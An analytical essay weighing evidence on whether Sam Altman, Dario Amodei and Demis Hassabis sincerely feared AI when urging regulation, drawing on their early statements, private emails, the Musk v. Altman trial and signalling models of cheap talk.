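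The clearest contrast with 2023 is a BBC interview by Ahmed, *Google's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said there were valid concerns about AI and that people should debate them decades in advance. He worried about "unintended things" that the builders might have missed. But he said it was "much too early" for regulation because nobody yet knew what to regulate. He expected research over the next decade to show how to build goals and values into machines, which would in turn suggest what to put into a regulatory framework.

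Two years later, in a Cambridge talk reported by International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, he criticised celebrities who commented on AI while knowing very little about it, and said that "the general meme of fearfulness" drove reasoned debate away. He had rebuked Bill Gates and Elon Musk for their remarks. But in the same talk he described a real danger, a self-improving program that could rewrite its source code without human oversight.

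By January 2023 Hassabis was giving a warning himself, in the interview for *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream*, and by October he wanted the world to act immediately. The timing roughly fits what he had told the BBC, since eight of the ten years he mentioned had passed and the technology had moved much faster than he expected. It also fits a strategic motive. Google had no reason to want a regulator in 2015, but by 2023 governments were about to write rules anyway, so it had some reason to help shape them.

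### Donors, recruits and status

Warning about AI could benefit a laboratory even before it had a product, because it needed money and talented researchers, and some of the people who could provide them were afraid of AI. When Wiblin interviewed Amodei, OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 employees. Its main donors were Altman, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk, who had warned about AI in public for years. The podcast was partly career advice for people who wanted to work on AI safety, and OpenAI was hiring for its safety team. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also received a little of this kind of funding, through a Future of Life Institute grant to one of its co-authors.

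This objection is stronger against Amodei than against Altman, because Amodei worked on AI safety and needed others to think it mattered. Yet he told potential recruits that things would probably turn out fine and that some of his work might prove irrelevant to safety. Someone trying to recruit through fear would have made the risks sound worse. He also said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI, but that isn't evidence of sincerity, because anyone can say it and there was not yet much money to be made.

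Companies could also have a commercial reason to do safety research. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports that Amodei thought the most valuable safety work also helped to solve present-day problems, such as teaching a machine a goal that its programmers can't write down. The blogger asked why anyone would then need altruistic reasons to do it. Amodei answered that the work brought more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so companies would tend to do too little of it.

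The objection is weaker for Hassabis because of his main backer, Peter Thiel, who supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Thiel had said in 2009 that he worried more about machines taking too long to overtake people than about a robot uprising, so a founder who wanted his money had no reason to exaggerate the danger. If HeraldNet's story is right, Hassabis raised the danger with him anyway, which counts slightly in favour of his sincerity.

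### Could the belief have lapsed?

Developments in AI before 2023 make it less likely that Altman and Amodei had lost their earlier fear of AI and kept only the language. Altman had listed learning and creativity as areas where AI had made little progress, and by 2023 GPT-4 was passing exams and writing verse. Amodei told jefftk in 2017 that the risk would be much higher if AGI came soon, for instance because it needed only existing methods and a lot more scale. Over the next six years, companies made models larger, and the models kept improving. By their own earlier standards, both men should have been more worried in 2023 than before.

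But their interests had grown over the same years, and perhaps Altman's optimism had too. In the second essay he wrote that superhuman machines solving humanity's problems was "not the default case". In 2023, OpenAI cited the enormous benefits it expected from such machines as a reason to build them. Altman could also have remained afraid but acted for other reasons, like the cigarette executive who asked for a ban on advertising.

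But that executive had never asked for regulation before it suited him. Altman had asked for a new agency in 2015, so it is harder to argue that he thought of regulation only when he had a lead to defend.

### Quotations that survive

Anyone defending an executive will look for his most alarming old remarks, and even people who aren't very worried make some. Suppose that two executives each make 200 public remarks about AI. One is worried and says something alarming one time in five, while the other isn't worried and does so one time in fifty. A defender looking for three alarming quotations is almost certain to find them for the first executive and has about a three in four chance of finding them for the second. He is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to find three such quotations if the executive is worried.

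Altman's joke about the end of the world should be given less weight for this reason, since it is one line from an interview, quoted by an institute that was pleased to have his support. Cutting Legg's interview changed its meaning considerably. International Business Times quoted his statement that "human extinction will probably occur" but left out his explanation that extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. His estimate of 5 to 50 per cent applied only to extinction within a year.

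Selection is less of a problem with whole essays, because a reader can see the doubts along with the warnings. Altman's two essays contain plenty of both. For Hassabis, selection may even favor reassuring statements over warnings. Reporters in 2015 were asking him to respond to Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had just said that AI might end mankind, and the head of Google's AI laboratory was likely to sound soothing by comparison.

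### How much each record is worth

Altman's record is the strongest of the three. It contains the claim about extinction, his reasoning and a request for a new agency, all written when he had little to gain. That early request comes close to showing what he would have done if OpenAI had not stood to benefit. The record is good evidence that he believed in the danger, and moderate evidence that this belief could lead him to ask for regulation. But writing a blog post was much easier than living under a law would have been, and the essays don't show whether he wanted licensing in 2023 for safety or to benefit OpenAI.

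Amodei's early record is good evidence that he believed AI could be dangerous, but weak evidence of why he asked Congress for mandatory tests in 2023. He worked on safety for years, took the possibility of extinction seriously in interviews and didn't exaggerate it when doing so might have helped him recruit. But his early work focused on research. In 2017 he mentioned cooperating with policymakers as a small part of his team's work, and he proposed no rules for them to adopt. Evidence of his motive for the 2023 request has to come from what he did after this early period.

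Without Legg's words, the record for Hassabis is weak. His own statements show a steady interest in safety and a fairly specific worry about self-improving machines, but for a long period he also told the public to calm down and said that regulation was premature. His statements count against the idea that he used fear to advertise DeepMind, since he passed up several chances to do so. But they are weak evidence that fear led him to call for international oversight in 2023.

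## What private records show

Hassabis spent much of 2015 telling the public that dangerous AI was a long way off, but he sounded more worried in private. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Elon Musk, who had just helped found OpenAI, to object to the lab's promise to publish its work. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email from the court record of Musk v. Altman, in which Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem", and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He sent Musk a link to Scott Alexander's essay criticising OpenAI's plan.

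### Who was meant to read it

An executive speaking in public may say whatever suits the customers, investors and governments listening. In private, he can admit to motives he would not want reported. If Altman had made up the fears he described to the Senate, he might have told a colleague so. Nobody has reported an email in which he did, although Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for one. This is weak evidence that he was sincere. If one liar in four would leave such a message where lawyers could find it, finding none multiplies the odds of honest belief by only 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3.

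Even a private statement is unreliable evidence of what its writer believes if the writer has reason to please the recipient. Many of Altman's disclosed emails went to Musk, who was rich, famous and already frightened of AI, and whose help Altman wanted. Altman took care over what he sent him. When Musk complained in October 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman asked Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, to read a draft of his reply. In February 2023, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he told Musk "You're my hero" while protesting about Musk's public attacks on OpenAI.

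Executives know that a court may one day read their emails, and the public can read only the emails that somebody chose to release. Musk's side used emails that made Altman look greedy or dishonest. OpenAI published its own selection, with a timeline in which Musk demanded "majority equity, absolute control".

### Altman's plans in 2015

On 25 May 2015, a few months after his essays on superhuman machines, Altman sent Musk the idea that became OpenAI. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world and start-up-style pay for the staff. He ended by saying that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two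 hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

Altman already held the race argument before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it in 2023 to fend off a pause. But he gave no reason to think that AI was unstoppable or that Google would be a worse builder than he would. He was also arguing for something he wanted to do, so he could have written the email out of motivated reasoning as easily as careful thought.

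Altman's private promise to Musk to support all regulation is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. There was no AI regulation to support at the time, and Musk would have welcomed the promise. Altman's public essay that spring, which also asked for regulation, is better evidence because many of its readers were investors and founders who disliked the idea.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it wasn't clear what that meant, five people would decide, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He also raised a "regulation letter" that he and Musk had evidently discussed. He thought they should "wait for this to get going" before releasing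 it. He would introduce the letter by saying that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking a lot about the constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and expected more people to back the letter once it was out. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

A critic could cite this as evidence of strategic interest. Altman was timing a letter calling for regulation around the launch of his own laboratory, when he would have an organisation to promote. Legislators who took up the letter would naturally have turned to that organisation for advice. The introduction he had in mind was also slightly false, because it implied that building AI had led him to think about constraints, when he had published a list of them months earlier.

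But he did plan to ask for constraints on his own future work when nobody was pressing him to. A frightened founder might reasonably wait to make that appeal until he was building AI, because it would then get more attention than an appeal from an onlooker. Senator Durbin's surprise in 2023 that companies were asking for regulation suggests this reasoning was sound.

Altman would have had reason to delay the letter whether he was sincerely worried or scheming, so the email is little evidence of his motive either way. It is stronger evidence about his candour. He was willing to stage a public appeal so that it looked more spontaneous than it was, which makes it harder to treat his manner before the Senate eight years later as unrehearsed, even if he believed what he said there.

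Another email, of 20 November 2015, is more favourable to Altman. He told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk was again likely to welcome such a promise, but the rule was specific, it restricted Altman's own laboratory, and Musk, as a future director, could hold him to it.

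### Openness as a way to recruit

Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. Sutskever replied within the hour, accepting that Alexander's objection would hold if AI improved very suddenly. He wrote that it would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

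Three weeks earlier, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's AI would be open source and usable by everyone. Sutskever's email suggests that at least one co-founder did not expect this openness to last and valued it partly because it attracted staff. The email contains nothing written by Altman. The founders did not keep the possibility of sharing less secret. In March 2016 Brockman showed Musk an answer he had prepared for Wired, which said that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI has since quoted Sutskever's email in its defence, to argue that Musk always knew the mission did not require giving AGI away.

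A reputation for caring about safety also helped with hiring. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman expected DeepMind to make his new staff large counteroffers. He told Musk that everyone felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side". In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." People can say this and also believe that they are in the right. But these emails confirm that the founders knew such talk was useful, which weakens the defence based on Altman's early statements.

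### "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money for computers, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start, and Altman wanted to be chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever emailed both men for himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his terms could make him a dictator if the company succeeded. They told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgements fully, "because we don't understand your cost function". A cost function is what a machine-learning system is trained to reduce, so they meant that they could not tell what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting the title had kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and asked how it was connected to his political goals.

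Altman replied the next morning with one line about his enthusiasm for the non-profit structure. In court in 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman what the political goals were, and Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

These were questions, and the two men asked them during a negotiation. In the same email, they admitted that the prospect of money had been driving their own decisions. They also said Altman had "stood his ground" on who would control AGI in the long run, while they had been ready to ignore the issue. That supports what Altman told the jury, as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), that the founders had not wanted AGI to be "under the control of any one person". The principle was convenient for Altman, who was competing with Musk for the top job, but his colleagues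 at the time thought he was right to insist on it.

The email matters mainly because Sutskever and Brockman, who wrote it, had worked with Altman for nearly two years and still could not tell what motivated him. Gary Marcus, by contrast, vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023 after sitting next to him at a hearing. The email also suggests that critics who look only for a financial motive may be looking for the wrong one, since his colleagues were asking about position and political ambition.

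### Brockman's journal

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and some of the most quoted evidence came from Brockman's journal. In an entry from the 2017 negotiations he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Roytburg dates it to September, Local News Matters to August). That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Afterwards Brockman wrote that if they turned it into a public-benefit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". AP reported that his stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

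Brockman had no reader to flatter in his journal, so it is unusually good evidence about him. He wanted to be very rich, and he could see that he might be misleading a donor. He was also one of Altman's co-authors on OpenAI's May 2023 post on superintelligence, so it is reasonable to ask how far money shaped its proposals. But the entries are about a company's structure, and he wrote them more than five years before anyone at OpenAI asked Congress to require licences. They are relevant to Altman only because he gave Musk the same assurance, and they don't record what Altman privately thought of it.

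### November 2023

Six months after the Senate hearing, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications". He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

All three gave evidence at the trial. In video testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Toner said that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns to her. She said there was "no single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley spoke of repeated crises and lies, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice).

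Documents from the time support the same conclusion. Before Altman was dismissed, Sutskever sent other directors memos about him as disappearing messages, so he was probably not writing with a court in mind. Reporters for The New Yorker saw the memos in 2026 and published extracts. In one memo, Sutskever begins by listing things that Altman consistently did, and the first item, as Tech Brew noted, is "Lying". Sutskever also alleges that Altman deceived colleagues about internal safety procedures.

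Altman denied that the board had removed him for lying and attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo asked whether business associates had called him deceptive, he said, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Some of his accusers had reasons to resent him. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with him, and Sutskever went on to found a rival company. But Sutskever also had a lot to lose by damaging OpenAI, since he estimated his remaining stake in it at about $7 billion (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

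Two books published in 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, covered the dispute before the trial. Both rely heavily on interviews, and memories of a bitter fight are weaker evidence than memos written during it. Hagey also covers Loopt, the start-up Altman ran in his twenties, where by her account senior employees twice asked the board to remove him, though a director denied that the attempts were serious. An older colleague told her that Altman tended to blur the difference between what he thought he might achieve and what he had achieved. If that is right, his fault is closer to self-deception, or to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, than to lying.

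If Altman often misled colleagues, his own word that he was afraid is weaker evidence, but it doesn't follow that he was unafraid. Sutskever worried that power over AI might go to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". For a person like that, the useful evidence is what he says to people who don't want to hear it. The 2015 essays pass this test fairly well, but his Senate testimony fails it because the senators were delighted with what he said.

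The complaint about oversight bears more directly on the 2023 proposals. Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could stop his company, but by the autumn the members of OpenAI's board, which already had the power to stop him, thought he was resisting their oversight. He could answer that he had lost confidence in those directors, not in being overseen. But he told the court that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me". Someone who badly wanted restraint would probably have been less selective about who restrained him, so this is moderate evidence against reading his calls for regulation as sincere concern.

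Molo made a more damaging claim, that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. If true, this would conflict sharply with Altman's request in May 2023 for compulsory tests before deployment. In front of the jury, Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, to assume the claim was true. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, but he was not there to testify about whether it had happened.

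Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company shifted its focus from research toward products, and that it dissolved her team in 2024. Her testimony is about how the company changed, so Altman could still have meant what he said in 2023.

### A verdict about a deadline

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, AP reported. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman or Brockman lied to Musk, still less whether the warnings of 2023 were sincere. The judge had made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers in her courtroom, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

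Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the case as a contest over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. The lawyers argued it that way, and readers of the testimony can form an opinion on that question, but the jury did not decide it.

### What Anthropic told investors

The public record on Amodei is much thinner. The best-known item is a presentation Anthropic used to raise money in early 2023, a few months before he testified. TechCrunch obtained it, and other outlets repeated the main passages. Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, costing $1 billion over 18 months (Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*). Anthropic wrote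 that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire (2023)).

The passages reported in the press are useful evidence for the charge of entrenchment, because in them Anthropic told investors that the leaders' advantage might soon become permanent. In 2017, Amodei had justified building powerful AI by saying that people needed to be at the forefront to make it safe. Anthropic instead promised investors a position that nobody could challenge.

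However, investors like to hear that, so people writing a presentation to raise money would tend to say it whatever they feared. Nobody has shown that Amodei wrote the sentence himself, though as chief executive he was responsible for it. "Anyone" may also include OpenAI or mean only newcomers. If it means only newcomers, Anthropic could have hoped to keep pace with its main rivals without overtaking them.

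The prediction also fits a sincere fear. Someone who thinks the leaders of 2026 will be too far ahead to catch has a strong reason to want careful people among them and rules in place before then. The prediction also makes Amodei's remark to the Senate about a slowdown stronger evidence of sincerity. His company was then behind OpenAI and was telling investors it had about three years to catch up. A general slowdown would have put that plan at risk, so he had more to lose by mentioning one than the testimony alone shows.

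The New Yorker has also made public some of Amodei's private notes from his years at OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that he wrote in them, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) pointed out that Amodei and Sutskever both later started their own AI companies. The notes are consistent with a sincere motive for leaving, distrust of the person in charge of a dangerous technology, and nearly as consistent with ordinary rivalry. They do not cover what Amodei wanted from governments.

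### How little there is from Hassabis

Hassabis's email to Musk is some evidence that his concern was sincere. He was writing to a competitor three weeks after OpenAI had begun competing with DeepMind for staff, and he may have wanted to talk it out of a policy of openness that attracted scientists. But that policy also gave his own company free research. The researcher Andrej Karpathy told Musk in 2018 that by publishing its work OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", since Google could easily copy any advance. Hassabis also expressed in the email the worry about proliferation that he raised in his 2023 reply to Yann LeCun, so he did not invent that worry once Google had a chatbot to protect.

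Most of the other private material about Hassabis comes from other people. Musk told Brockman in 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that they too feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, later discussed him in testimony for the lawsuit, and Nadella recalled his background in game design (PC Gamer). These are the impressions of rivals, none of whom had first-hand knowledge of what he wanted from a regulator.

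His private record looks cleaner than Altman's partly because hardly anyone has seen it. Some of Altman's emails became public because Elon Musk, a wealthy former partner with a grievance, sued him and could demand documents. The email from Hassabis came out only because he had sent it to Musk.

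## What the executives gave up for safety and what they did not

Altman's private emails are about as hard to judge for sincerity as his testimony, because in both he chose his words for people whose help he wanted. Actions can be better evidence of sincerity, because an executive who gives something up for safety has made a sacrifice to back his words. But the sacrifice may turn out to be small or profitable, and a promised one may never happen.

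### What a senator can learn from talk

Cheap talk is communication in which the speaker gives up nothing. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, economists' models of it also assume that the listener can't verify what the speaker says. Executives' warnings about future AI come close to cheap talk.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

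Suppose that the danger of AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that senators want the strictness of the rules to equal the danger. An executive knows the danger, but he would profit from strict rules and wants the strictness to be 0.1 higher than the danger. If he named a number, he would be tempted to exaggerate it, and the senators would stop believing his numbers. He can still credibly say "low" or "high". If the senators hear "low", they conclude that the danger is below 0.3 and set the strictness at 0.15. If they hear "high", they conclude that it is above 0.3 and choose 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the executive wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

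The boundary between the two words is ½ − 2b, where b is the gap between what the executive and the senators want. When b reaches ¼, the boundary falls to zero, so he would say "high" whatever he knew and the senators would learn nothing. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, but if their interests are directly opposed, his words are no more informative than babbling. The senators who questioned Altman did not know how large the gap was, so they could not tell how informative his warning was.

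### When an act separates believers from others

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can carry information that talk can't. A worker may prove her ability with a degree, for example, if studying is harder for less able people. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that a signal is informative only if it is easier for some kinds of sender to send than for others. University of Michigan's *Hidden Characteristics III* likewise stresses that a signal fails if it is also worth sending for the people it is supposed to exclude.

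An executive who believes in the danger gets something from a safety measure that a non-believer does not, namely the safety. Let C be what the measure costs him and his company, G any commercial gain from it, R the value of looking sincere, and S what the extra safety is worth to a believer. A non-believer acts if R + G is greater than C, and a believer acts if R + G + S is. The act therefore separates them when

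R + G < C < R + G + S

In an invented example, R is 7 and S is 6.

| Act | Cost | Commercial gain | Does a believer do it? | Does a non-believer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | 0.1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Delaying a product | 10 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Delaying a product when customers like caution | 10 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Giving up the lead for good | 20 | 0 | No | No |

Signing the CAIS statement belongs in the top row because it didn't commit anyone to anything. An executive who sincerely believed in the danger might also refuse a very large sacrifice, so critics can't treat a refusal in the bottom row as proof of insincerity.

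The race argument makes sacrifices harder to interpret. An executive who thinks a careless rival will build the same system anyway expects little safety from stopping alone, so he behaves like someone who doesn't believe in the danger, however frightened he is. But testing his own company's models makes them safer whatever rivals do, so the race argument doesn't excuse breaking a promise about testing.

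### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI's founders gave up the usual ways of raising money and getting rich when they set it up as a non-profit in 2015, because a non-profit has no shares to sell or hand out. Altman testified that he gave the non-profit $3.75 million at the start and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg Government. Brockman planned to donate $100,000 but never did.

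The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, then worth $10 million. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that Brockman would now have "a greater allegiance to Sam".

Altman made these sacrifices years before OpenAI had anything to sell, so they are fairly good evidence that he cared about the project. They are weaker evidence that he feared AI, because the charitable mission helped so much with hiring that an ambitious founder also had reason to make them.

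The founders changed OpenAI's nonprofit structure when it limited how much money they could raise. After Musk stopped donating, Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable sources, The Mendocino Voice reported, but they thought they needed billions. In 2019, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out no more than $1 billion. That limit would have deterred few investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in 2025, which removed the cap.

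The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, did keep a large share of the wealth. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Investors and staff would probably own most of that if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, so the original structure did cost them something. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its holdings. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the size of the endowment was no defence, just as a man who robs a bank of a million dollars can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind.

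The foundation's control over the company matters more for safety than the foundation's money. That control proved weak in November 2023, when directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats on his return, as WTOP News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) recalls. Altman is now chief executive of both the foundation and the company it oversees. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman at first resisted the question, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

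### Altman's missing shares

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If he had taken shares, they might now be worth as much as Brockman's. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts Altman's salary at about $76,000 a year and reports that Brockman urged him to take equity.

At the trial, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he had not mentioned to the senators. The interest seems small. He called it a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" in a Vanity Fair interview that Dina covered in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026).

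His investments in OpenAI's business partners are much larger. A trial exhibit described in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion, in which he held $1.7 billion at the end of 2025. He first invested in Helion in 2015, and in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with it and vouched for the deal, so he already had a way to profit from OpenAI's growth when he testified the next spring. He said he recused himself at both companies from the agreement they signed in 2024. A licensing agency for AI would also raise the value of a fusion company only indirectly, so these investments give him only a weak motive for the 2023 proposal.

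Altman's refusal of equity is good evidence that he didn't ask for licensing in order to get rich. But it isn't evidence that he feared AI, because going without shares doesn't make AI any safer. He may also have wanted a reward other than money. When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. He could lose that job if OpenAI fell behind, whether or not he owned shares.

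Altman now regrets taking no equity in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair that it had become a "big trust-destroying thing", since most people don't think about money that way. Giving up money convinces people of someone's sincerity only if they can understand why he would do it, and people who couldn't imagine turning down billions seem to have assumed that Altman was hiding something.

### Promises that OpenAI did not have to keep, and one that it did

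OpenAI made its most drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Investors and staff could lose nearly everything if OpenAI kept this promise, but it has never had to keep it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so even a founder with no intention of stopping could have approved the clause. Altman's recent views fit the promise badly. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports an interview in which he said it was much better for the world to have several competing AI efforts, because he feared that otherwise one person, company or country might gain too much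 power. This is a real safety argument, but it also suits a company that does not want to step aside. The charter was based on the opposite worry, that competition in the last stages of development would leave too little time for precautions.

OpenAI's promise about computing power was easier to check. In July 2023, two months after Altman testified, the company set up a team to work out how to control superhuman AI. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, to be provided over the next four years. Keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with fewer chips for its products, and it was already short of chips that spring.

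OpenAI's promise to give its safety team a fifth of its computing power was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what the company had in July 2023. If the total later doubled three times, the team's share would fall to one-fortieth. OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the original amount. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything near 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both of its leaders resigned.

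The race is a poor excuse for not keeping the promise, since OpenAI was already racing when it made it, and giving up a fifth of its existing chips would not have taken it out of the race. OpenAI gained publicity and recruits from the promise in 2023 and mostly avoided giving up the chips. Altman may have meant the promise when OpenAI made it, then given in to product teams that needed the same chips. That would be weakness of will, and it would also mean that he was not afraid enough to hold firm in an ordinary budget dispute.

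### Anthropic's late start and its dropped pledge

Amodei left OpenAI, and in 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic. They were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They gave up good positions at a leading laboratory for a company with no product. When an interviewer listed Amodei among the people who had left to start rival laboratories, Altman offered a less flattering explanation, that many people come to trust only themselves to build AI because the stakes are so high. Altman is a competitor, but even by his account the founders took the stakes seriously.

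After leaving, they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and by November 2026 each founder was worth over $20 billion. But Brockman, who stayed at OpenAI, has about $30 billion, so leaving was not clearly the better way to get rich. The comparison is rough because Brockman was a founder of OpenAI and probably received more shares than Amodei would have by staying. The departure is modest evidence that Amodei believed in the danger, and about equally good evidence that he wanted to be in charge.

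Claude's delayed release is better evidence. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 essay, the company explained that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken the lead in chatbots.

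Anthropic and its investors bore the loss from delaying its chatbot before AI had drawn much attention from the public or Congress. An executive without fears about AI might also have waited if his company was short of chips or he thought the product was too rough. Nobody knew in mid-2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Amodei may have thought he was giving up less than he now appears to have given up. If 30 in 100 frightened executives would have waited, and 10 in 100 unworried ones, the delay would triple the odds that he was frightened. These figures are guesses, but few of the three men's other acts would be even that strong a sign of fear.

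In September 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause development of more dangerous models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

An executive convinced by the race argument has a good reason for this change, since a company that stops alone may let a competitor take the lead. But Anthropic also had close competitors in 2023, and Amodei had been using a version of the argument since 2017. By 2026 the dangerous capabilities were much nearer, and so was the point at which keeping the pledge would require a large sacrifice. Anthropic at least withdrew it openly. The episode is moderate evidence that the original pledge was less of a sacrifice than it looked, and it weakens any defence of Amodei that relies on the pledge.

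### What Hassabis asked of Google

When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board. *DeepMind and Google* describes a legal agreement that would give such a board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. This demand could have lowered the price or driven away the buyer. Hassabis made it in a private negotiation, nine years before he had a chatbot business to protect.

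It is less clear that the concession required anyone to give anything up. Google never announced who sat on the board, and there is no public sign that the board stopped a project. DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't think a single corporation should control such a powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

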